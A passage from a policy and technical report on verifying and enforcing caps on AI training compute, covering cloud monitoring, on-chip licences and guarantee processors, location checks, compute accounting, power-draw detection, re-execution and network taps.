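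Many harmless customers would also exceed the inspection threshold. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect only a few companies to rent on this scale, but that already seems outdated. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, each considerably faster than an H100, would probably trigger an inspection.

Seferis and Fist tested the method only by reasoning through three cases, not by running it on real or simulated workloads. The cases were jobs in sequence, jobs in parallel, and training disguised as something else. In the third case, they argue that a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the compute, speed and bandwidth that training needs, so the job still exceeds the thresholds. This is a good argument for simple thresholds, but it doesn't apply to a classifier that relies on subtler patterns.

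They concede that the second stage would not connect parallel jobs if those jobs could train a single model while exchanging almost no data. The experiments they cite cut communication by a factor of about 500, but with models of at most a billion parameters on four servers of eight H100s each. For a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, one full copy of the parameters is about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so even rare exchanges would be easy to notice.

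Training across distant sites has advanced since those experiments. Ansari reports that models of up to 10 billion parameters have been trained across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, whose sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and predicts that such training will be difficult to detect unless providers share information.

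### A provider with a reason to look away

All these methods assume that the provider wants to find violations. A textbook model called the inspection game gives an idea of what happens when it has little to lose by missing them. If no customers cheat, the provider saves money by not checking, but once it stops checking, cheating pays. The two sides settle where the provider is indifferent between checking and not checking:

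share of customers who cheat = cost of a check ÷ provider's loss from a missed violation

If a thorough check costs $10,000 and a missed violation costs the provider $100,000, 10% of customers cheat. Raising the provider's loss to $1 million reduces this to 1%. In this simple model, a larger fine for the customer doesn't change the share who cheat, because the provider responds by checking less often. This is an argument for penalising providers as well as developers.

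At present, providers have a financial reason not to cut off customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 10,000-chip cluster earns its owner $480,000 a day, and that income stops when the owner cuts off the customer. The provider may also own part of the customer. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each would reduce the value of its own investment by cutting off that developer.

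The AI Now Institute (2023), a research group critical of the industry, told the US Federal Trade Commission that the few large cloud companies also had a head start in large-scale AI. *What Regulators Should Do About the AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, says that providers sometimes fund in advance the compute that start-ups then rent from them. A provider that enforces a compute cap on a start-up it has funded this way is acting partly against its own investment.

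A provider that develops AI itself may also be too eager to cut off a rival. Its records of the rival's chips and hours could reveal when the rival's next model is coming and roughly how large it will be, and a false alarm that stopped the rival's run for a week would benefit the provider. An independent body could reduce both risks by receiving the usage records directly and deciding when to order a cut-off. It could check those records against a power meter outside the provider's control.

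### Privacy and commercial secrets

Sharing records among providers would spread this sensitive information further. Seferis and Fist's code numbers would hide customers' names, but so few companies train at the frontier that competitors could often guess which one was running a large job. A central body that kept the totals to itself would expose less information.

Lu is concerned about governments that want to see more than totals. She thinks American law probably allows a government to require reports of objective measures, such as how much processing power a customer used and how long it trained. Forcing a provider to open encrypted data could be an unconstitutional search, and forcing it to write decryption tools would probably violate its freedom of speech. The Commerce Department's draft rule came close to exceeding these limits, because it depended partly on what a model could do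 and did not explain how a provider was supposed to find that out.

A cap on total compute raises fewer of these problems because the provider can enforce it from billing records. Checking a declared allocation, by contrast, would normally require reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues hope confidential computing will eventually let customers prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest. According to Ansari, the versions available on AI chips did not yet support work spread over many chips, so they could not cover a large training run.

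### Developers that own their data centres

Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that train on their own chips, such as Google and Meta, so that none could avoid the rules by describing its AI laboratory's work as internal use. That would give regulators usage records they otherwise lack. But Google would have a conflict of interest, because it would be responsible for cutting off its own laboratory, Google DeepMind.

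A regulator could install a power meter at such a company's site and might well detect an undeclared run within a day. To stop the run, the regulator would need a court order, the cooperation of the electricity supplier, or some control over the chips themselves.

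## Limits built into the chip

Several research groups have proposed AI chips that would work only with a licence, so that a regulator could stop a training run by withholding one. A protected circuit would count the chip's operations and stop the chip when it reached the licensed number. The limit would hold even for a developer that owns its data centre and ignores its declared allocation. No manufacturer sells an AI chip of this kind. Ansari, who surveyed the designs in April 2026, judged them plausible but found no working prototype.

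### Counting, licensing and stopping

The licence depends on digital signatures. The regulator signs each licence with a secret private key, and the manufacturer builds a matching public key into the chip. The public key can confirm a signature but can't create one, so an owner who extracts it still can't write a licence. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The protected circuit generates a random number. It sends this to the regulator with an attestation, which is a signed statement of the chip's identity, its firmware (built-in software) and its current count.
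2. If the statement is in order, the regulator signs a licence that contains the random number, an allowance in FLOP and perhaps an expiry date.
3. The circuit checks the signature and the random number, then adds the allowance to a counter. Because the random number ties the licence to one request, the owner can't load it twice or copy it to another chip.
4. The circuit lowers the counter as the chip works.
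5. When the counter reaches zero or the licence expires, the circuit stops the chip.

Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that would put about 10,000 copies of such a circuit on each chip. Every copy controls some logic that the chip needs, so disabling a few would achieve little. Each copy takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. A gentler scheme from RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Similarly, Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock later.

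Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and the developer with 10,000 chips receives a licence for 10^21 FLOP on each. At 40% utilisation, a chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and uses up its allowance in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The 40-day run then stops, even if nobody has noticed it. If the chips slowed to 1% of their normal speed instead of stopping, the remaining 11 days of work would take about three years.

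A licence that simply expires after 29 days would be easier to build, because the circuit would need a clock but no operation counter. It would also be less exact:

| Licence for each chip | Utilisation | Run stops on | Total by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 40% | day 29 | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^21 FLOP | 60% | day 19 | 10^25 FLOP |
| 29 days | 40% | day 29 | 10^25 FLOP |
| 29 days | 60% | day 29 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

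The regulator could also issue the allowance in instalments. A chip running at 40% utilisation performs about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. If the regulator issued only that much at a time, it could respond to a violation by refusing the next instalment, and the run would stop within about a week. But every data centre would then depend on the regulator's servers, and a long enough outage would stop them all.

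Licences of this kind limit individual chips, but the cap is meant to limit training runs. A chip that serves customers uses up its allowance on work the cap isn't meant to restrict. A developer with 100,000 licensed chips could also use them all for one run and reach 10^26 FLOP without any chip exceeding its limit of 10^21 FLOP. To apply the cap to a run, the chips have to combine their counts.

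### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The most detailed proposal for doing this is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in an enclosure with a much smaller computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in or out. It could confirm that a model's training used less than 10^25 FLOP, without revealing the exact total or anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking any run above a threshold that has no valid licence. This would nearly meet Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor if the enclosure resists tampering and the processor is simple enough for outsiders to inspect.

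A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes what the parts would have to do. The guarantee processor should be able to repeat a sample of the chip's calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192 similar computing units, and checking one of them would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Governments that distrust each other would also need to know that nobody had hidden a back door in the processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen processors. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority.

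The enclosure could be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can see whether somebody has opened it. In a tamper-responsive enclosure, sensors erase the secret keys if an intruder breaks a fine conductive mesh in the walls. They can also disable the chip permanently, for instance by discharging capacitors through it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

Evidence of tampering is enough to deter a developer that wants to appear compliant, but one that no longer cares could open the enclosure, lose the ability to prove compliance and carry on training. A cap meant to survive open defiance therefore needs the tamper-responsive version, which is harder to build. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip. A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, would be quicker to design. But repairing one broken chip would mean breaking the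 seal, and a single successful break-in would remove the cap from many chips.

The rules must be able to change, at least to lower the cap as algorithms improve. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the named parties had signed it, say three out of five. Moving a threshold within an agreed range might take fewer signatures than rewriting the whole rule set, and an update could change who has to approve the next one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could require an update every three months or so and block the chip if none arrived. Then an owner could not avoid a stricter cap by keeping the old firmware.

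### Adding up a run across many chips

Petrie and Aarne sketch how the guarantee processors could jointly count the compute used across chips. Each processor starts its count at zero after a restart that clears the chip's memory, and keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work has reached it. When a chip sends data to another, it attaches its whole log. The receiving processor copies any entries it lacks, and where both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher figure. The sum of the entries is the total compute that went into the data.

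Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | Log on chip A | Log on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

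Both logs now correctly add up to 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

On the 10,000-chip cluster, each chip's log entry would reach 10^21 FLOP on day 29, bringing the total to the cap. If the developer used half the chips to serve customers and never trained on the results, those chips would stay out of the run's log, and the other half could train for 58 days. A run on 100,000 chips would have to stop after about three days. The log for a million chips takes up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data they normally exchange during training.

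Data from outside the cluster is harder to control. A half-trained model is a file of numbers, and if it could re-enter the system as ordinary data, the compute already used to train it would not be counted. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to confirm the source of large amounts of incoming data, or else delay its entry. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 10 restarts and at least 30 months.

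The wait is a much smaller obstacle when the excess is small. Without the audit, the developer whose 40-day run stops on day 29 could wait three months and then do the last 11 days of training. The cap would only delay the run, which would finish about 130 days after it began.

The log can also miss work that a chip never passes on, such as training samples the developer generates and throws away, although the EU's total can include them.

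### Expiring licences and limits on connections

Guarantee processors could instead limit which chips work together. Before a job starts, the developer would declare which chips will exchange data, and each guarantee processor would ask an outside authority to approve its list. The authority would reply with the public keys of the approved chips. The processor would then encrypt everything it sends so that only those chips can read it.

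Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between neighbouring chips, would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. As a rough guess, they consider a cost increase of 1% to 2% acceptable in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations require it.

A simpler proposal from RAND, Fixed Set, would allow fast connections only within a group of chips authorised in advance. It differs from an expiring licence in what happens when the developer stops cooperating.

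| | Expiring licence | Fixed group of chips |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | operations or time on each chip | how many chips can train one model at full speed |
| If the developer defies the regulator | chips stop when the licence runs out | chips keep running, but only in their groups |
| Regulator's continuing role | must renew every licence | none, unless the group changes |
| Main weakness | whoever issues licences can stop everyone | patience, and training methods that exchange little data |

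A fixed group of 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and nothing would stop it from continuing past that point. The limit therefore slows a run without capping its total compute, much like a cap on the number of chips in use at once. Its advantage is that nobody can use it to switch off a working data centre.

It is unclear how slow the connections outside the group would have to be. Ansari cites a figure of 1 gigabyte per second, which comes from a US Commerce Department request for comment, but found no quantitative study of what limit would prevent frontier training without affecting scientific computing. At that speed, sending all the parameters of Meta's largest Llama 3 model would take about 14 minutes. The distant sites that trained INTELLECT-1 went more than twice that long between exchanges, so this limit might slow a distributed run without preventing it.

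### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari surveys 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and rates each on a four-point scale. Some appear in two rows because they have an easier and a harder version.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | working prototypes or products exist | cloud usage records, workload classifiers for cooperative customers, power monitoring, analysis of chip trade data, physical inspection, cloud cut-offs, export controls, compute reporting rules |
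| Near-term | needs engineering but no basic research | classifiers that withstand disguise, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software, chip registries, attestation using existing products, external limits on cluster size, controls on the chip supply chain |
| Requires R&D | plausible, no working prototype | operation counting on the chip, attestation of whole workloads, attestation that resists hostile governments, cryptographic proof of training, flexHEG, off-switches, remote disablement, licences enforced by hardware |
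| Speculative | a concept with no clear route to a product | training that needs cryptographic approval from several parties, connection limits built into chips |

Eight mechanisms can be deployed now in at least one version. They rely on records, inspectors, sellers or cloud companies, and none limits a chip from the inside. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip counting, proof of training and hardware enforcement, are also the least mature. A chip that can verify how it is used would be most useful to governments that don't trust each other's cloud companies.

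The ratings reflect one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. A chip company may have made more progress in private. Several of the parts already exist in the H100, which has counters for its own operations, keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, and a way to attest to its firmware. The counters were built for debugging, however, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a cap if the owner is hostile. He would use them for domestic rules with cooperative providers and reserve the sealed guarantee processor for international agreements.

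Building in these limits would also take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier. If manufacturers began in earnest at the end of 2026, the process would finish between 2030 and 2034. Ansari warns that the opportunity may have passed by then, because the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily in its own.

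### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to limit how owners use its chips. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find one. In February, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. It offered miners a separate line of products. In May it extended the limit, under the name Lite Hash Rate, to newly made versions of several faster cards. According to Nvidia, the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software a computer uses to operate the card) checked one another so that owners could not remove the limit.

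In March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limit on mining speed on some computers by publishing a test driver that still contained internal development code. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. Makers of mining software recovered part of the lost speed on the other cards during 2021 and nearly all of it by May 2022. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, and Nvidia's drivers dropped the limit a month later.

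The limit lasted about 15 months and leaked throughout. Owners could make money by defeating it and faced no fine for doing so. It also had to recognise mining and leave all other work alone. A cap on training that exempted inference would likewise have to tell the two apart, but a plain operation counter would not. Because mining divides easily among cards, a miner could also make up for the lost speed by buying a second card.

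A regulator enforcing an AI cap would have some advantages that Nvidia lacked. It would deal with a fairly small number of large data centres instead of millions of anonymous buyers, and it could combine the chip's limit with inspections and penalties. But the driver error is a bad sign even for flexHEG. An enclosure doesn't stop a faulty update that carries all the right signatures, and asking several parties to sign helps only if at least one of them tests the update properly.

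### Old chips and determined owners

Nvidia's mining limit never applied to cards it had already sold, and a cap built into AI chips would also miss those already sold. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of when old chips stop mattering is for frontier training, which needs more compute every year. Under a fixed cap, old chips could matter for longer, because ten thousand H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in a month for as long as they work, and better algorithms will get more out of that compute. Their use would be part of U, the uncounted use.

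Petrie and Aarne reply that some existing machines could be upgraded. Operators could replace the network card, which handles a server's traffic with the rest of the cluster, with one that includes a guarantee processor. A firmware update could instead make existing chips depend on periodic authorisation. Both options are quicker than introducing new chips but less secure, and both need the owner's cooperation at least once. A developer that intends to exceed its allocation won't volunteer for this, so someone would have to know where its chips were and require the upgrade.

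Even with new chips, the owner possesses the hardware and has plenty of time to attack it. Ansari separates possible attackers by their resources. Ordinary companies would mostly look for software flaws, which existing protections can make hard to exploit. Better-funded groups in permissive countries could also measure or disturb a chip's electronics. Governments have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, and Petrie and Aarne think such attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

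But taking chips apart one by one is slow. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, the attack costs another $20,000 per chip, and one chip in three doesn't survive it. Each unlocked chip then costs $75,000, and 10,000 of them cost $750 million instead of $300 million. That would deter most companies, though perhaps not a government that thought it was losing an AI race. Petrie and Aarne say the real cost per chip is hard to estimate.

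A design flaw, stolen key or factory-installed back door that works on every chip could remove the limits from thousands of them without anyone opening an enclosure. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from governments. For treaties, he would settle for hardware that makes tampering detectable, with inspectors checking for signs of it, as in nuclear verification.

Developers may also divide a run among devices. Joint counting covers this as long as the data passes between guarantee processors, and the rules on outside data slow attempts to join separate runs. Neither helps if part of the work happens on chips without the mechanism. Ansari cites a blunter version of this objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require controlling all distributed computing. His claim seems too strong for frontier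 training today, which still needs specialised chips in large numbers, but it becomes more persuasive as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever issues expiring licences for chips can stop the chips by withholding new licences. This was already a diplomatic problem in 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Nvidia's reply that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

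Nvidia argues that a built-in control would help hackers and create a single point of failure, and that hardware flaws are permanent. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious weaknesses. Nvidia does accept monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

Much of this criticism is aimed at secret controls held by one party. FlexHEG's design would be public, several parties could share the keys, and Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Nvidia's point about hackers is harder to answer. In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and demanded that it remove the mining limit. The group also leaked certificates that other criminals used to pass off malware as genuine Nvidia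 software. Keys that could license or stop most of the world's AI chips would attract far more capable thieves.

Sharing the keys among governments doesn't remove the power to stop chips either. Suppose n governments hold keys and a licence needs k signatures. The chips stop once too few governments are willing to sign, which takes

n − k + 1 refusals

If five governments must all sign, any one can shut down everybody's chips by refusing. If three signatures are enough, a shutdown takes three refusals, but three governments can also license a run that the other two consider dangerous. Ansari reports proposals for both unanimous and majority approval, and says nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

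One possible basic rule that Petrie and colleagues list would irrevocably allow certain workloads, so that hospitals or small businesses, for example, could keep running theirs during a dispute. This would reduce what a hostile government could gain by refusing to sign, but somebody would have to police the exemption. Countries that import their chips may reject the idea anyway, because part of their infrastructure would depend on foreign consent.

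### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

By December 2026, the practical dispute in Washington was about a much weaker mechanism, which reports where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the chip itself reply sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

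In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The company confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. The tool then covered just over 100,000 chips, about as many as one large cluster contains.

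The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of location check for advanced chips sold abroad. The acceptable methods listed in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include timed signals, on-site audits, and certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips. A manufacturer might therefore be able to comply without adding anything to the chip.

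The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about Foster's account.

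The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would add it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December, when Senator Jim Banks urged the Senate to pass the chip measures without delay (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

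Neither the act nor Fleet Intelligence would limit how much compute a developer uses. A chip at its approved address passes the location check no matter which training run it is used for.

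## Checking what a declared data centre is running

A location check can confirm that a chip is at its approved address, but not what it is doing there. Even when a developer has declared a data centre, admitted inspectors and reported how it uses the chips, someone has to check that report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this check into two tasks. The verifier, which might be an international agency or a rival government, has to confirm that the declared work took place as described and complied with the rules, and that no other large job ran on the same chips. The paper adapts this division from nuclear inspections, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's declaration is correct and complete. Finding undeclared sites is a separate problem.

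How much checking a compute cap requires depends on what it limits. If it limits the chips a company owns, the verifier only has to count chips. If it limits each training run, the verifier has to check for both understated runs and undeclared runs, which a developer could hide among its customer traffic. Baker and colleagues expect a cheater to target the weakest check, so perfecting one achieves little if the other is poor.

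### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting is a way to look for missing jobs. The verifier starts with all the time the chips had available and subtracts what it can explain:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − verified work − idle time

Here is such an account for the 10,000-chip cluster over 30 days, with assumed figures for its use.

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7.2 million |
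| Verified training of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.25 million |
| Verified inference | 4.85 million |
| Idle time, measured by a meter | 0.6 million |
| Unexplained | 0.5 million |

A forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. A developer that used the whole unexplained remainder for it every month would need 14 months. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the proposed US–China treaty, would take six weeks. With the same percentages, a site with 100,000 chips would have 5 million unexplained chip-hours a month and could reach 10^25 FLOP in six weeks. An unexplained share of 7% may therefore be acceptable at one site and far too large at another.

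The available hours are easy to count, and a meter on each server's power supply can show whether its chips are busy or idle. That is already better than a disclosure report in which the company estimates its own idle time.

As with a cloud provider's records, the verifier has to convert verified work into chip-hours without knowing the developer's utilisation. If the developer reached 50% while the verifier assumed 40%, the declared training run would take only 1 million chip-hours, and the verifier would count another 250,000 as explained. Baker and colleagues therefore advise the verifier to assume a high utilisation. But then an honest developer that only manages 40% can't explain 250,000 of its hours, so they suggest giving it technical help to reach the assumed level.

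Inference is the least certain entry. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A 10% error in the inference entry would be 485,000 chip-hours, nearly as much as the remainder.

### Reading the power supply

The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from electricity use. Every operation takes energy, and a meter outside the chip doesn't rely on the developer's software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, to calculate how much hidden work even a perfect meter would fail to rule out.

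In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. It can exceed 100% because the chip handles some formats faster than others. The operator controls the format, the data and the chip's voltage, which all affect how much energy an operation takes. By scheduling work to match the expected energy use, the operator could hide at least 41% of capacity.

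Under the strictest extra conditions considered, which include rerunning the declared work at the same chip settings, the share fell to 0.059. If that share held for the 10,000-chip cluster, the meter would leave room for about 1.5 × 10^24 undeclared operations a month. A cheater might not be able to use all of it, but a verifier could not enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP from total energy alone.

Moment-to-moment changes in power draw reveal more than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. The detector was trained only on the declared work and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 periods in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It also flagged at least 99.9% of the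 five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five different ways. But the test model had only 168 million parameters, and no opponent adapted the disguises to this detector.

Other researchers have trained classifiers on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work on one H200. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chip's own sensors, which are easier to read, but a hostile operator could falsify their readings. Its dataset includes 59 training jobs disguised as other work. Kimpson cites a telemetry classifier whose detection rate fell to 43% for one disguise that was not in its training examples.

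If a detector learns only the declared work, its designers don't have to anticipate how a developer might disguise training, but they need a clean recording of that work. When Kimpson mixed training into the recording, the detector could later miss hidden training. The verifier would have to supervise the recording closely, and would still be wise to run some known training occasionally to check that the detector responds.

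### Running part of the work again

Compute accounting fails if the developer can report harmless jobs that never ran and use the chip-hours for something else. The usual remedy is re-execution, in which the verifier repeats part of the declared work and compares the results.

Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential version in 2023, based on saved snapshots of a model's parameters. It drew on a 2021 technique called proof-of-learning. For training, the check works roughly like this:

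1. The developer saves a snapshot at regular intervals and keeps the code and data it used in between.
2. The verifier picks some intervals at random.
3. On chips it trusts, the verifier loads the snapshot from the start of an interval and repeats the training up to the next one.
4. It compares its result with the developer's snapshot.

If a training run of 10^25 FLOP is divided into 1,000 equal intervals, repeating one interval takes 10^22 FLOP, or about 7,000 chip-hours. That would occupy 100 trusted chips for three days. Checking inference takes much less compute because the verifier can rerun individual requests.

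The verifier doesn't need to repeat much. With a share p of false entries and n random checks, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same calculation as for Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 projects. This assumes that checking a false entry always exposes it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives these results:

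| Entries checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of requests. Three thousand checks are as informative about a billion requests as about a million, so larger sites need a smaller share of their requests checked.

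Random sampling is much weaker when the false entries are few but important. A developer might present parts of different training runs as a single run, in which case only the intervals where the parts meet would be false. With one false interval in 1,000, a random sample of 30 would include it 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues would therefore also apply a test that takes little compute to every interval, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the parameters.

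A developer might also construct snapshots that pass the test without doing the declared training. To make this harder, the verifier can require random starting parameters and a random order of training data, and test whether each snapshot has memorised the data it saw most recently. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. A random order also cannot be fixed in advance when the model generates its own training data during training.

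Repeating a computation may not give exactly the same result, even when the developer is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If the verifier tolerates small differences, a cheater can hide something in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that inference can be repeated exactly if the developer records enough detail, such as the software version and the number of requests processed together. A software emulator reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia chip without needing the same hardware. The emulator is a proof of concept and isn't built for speed, and the demonstration doesn't cover training.

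### Network taps and isolated rooms

Re-execution checks the records a developer hands over, which the developer may have written after the fact. Cankaya's system overview describes a way for rival governments to collect evidence while the work is going on. It is meant for existing data centres and, in principle, off-the-shelf parts:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves each group of servers. They turn each batch into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the data.
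2. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The developer sends the data into an isolated room inside its own data centre. Computers there check it against the hashes, repeat the declared computation and test whether it complied with the rules.
5. A short verdict leaves the room, but only if the computers agree on it.

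The developer can't alter its records later because they would no longer match the hashes. If it can't produce the requested data, it fails the check.

The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer's side, one by the verifier's and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their answers match. The two governments therefore don't need a chip that both trust, which Cankaya considers close to impossible to make. The developer also recalculates the taps' hashes to check that the taps send out nothing else. Both sides have to inspect only simple parts without computing logic, such as a splitter that copies a light signal from one glass fibre into two. By contrast, flexHEG would need a guarantee processor that both sides accept. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a similar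 design for the tap itself.

Taps record communication, so they miss any computation whose results stay inside the group. Cankaya proposes comparing the recorded work with what the hardware could have done, which is compute accounting again. As an optional further check, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and asks for random pieces of it back within a strict time limit. A machine secretly storing another model wouldn't have room for all the data.

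Large training runs are harder to monitor this way than inference. A group of a few hundred chips might serve customers while exchanging little except text with the outside. The chips in a large training run exchange enormous amounts of data with each other, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap its much faster internal cables.

Cankaya doubts that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of compute spent on inference, are enough to expose secret AI development, and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. Collecting that evidence is more intrusive than counting chip-hours, but a verifier can hardly trust the count without knowing what the chips did. This kind of checking can expose a violation but can't stop a run.

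### Throttled groups of chips

In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing, which sells technology for verifying AI compute, proposes making a forbidden run too slow to be worthwhile. A data centre would be divided into groups of chips, each just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. In Lucid's example, a group is one rack of 72 Nvidia chips, and network equipment limits the rack's outside connection to 1 gigabit per second in each direction. The company calculates that this is at least twice what a group needs to serve customers.

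Training a model takes roughly six to ten times as much fast memory as running it. If the groups are the right size for today's largest models, which Lucid puts at about 6 trillion parameters, training a model ten times larger would take the memory of 36 to 71 groups. Those groups would have to exchange data constantly over the slow connections. A router would also send each incoming request to a random group, so that one group could not reliably pass its work to another.

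Lucid estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. In its example, a run that would normally take 32,000 chips three months would take 720,000 chips about four years.

These figures deserve some caution because Lucid has a commercial interest in the design and an AI research tool produced the appendix containing the calculations. In the appendix's less favourable cases, the penalty would fall to about 140 times if two unproven techniques worked, and to as little as 25 times if the operator could choose which groups share a router. Lucid therefore proposes that an auditor assign groups to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

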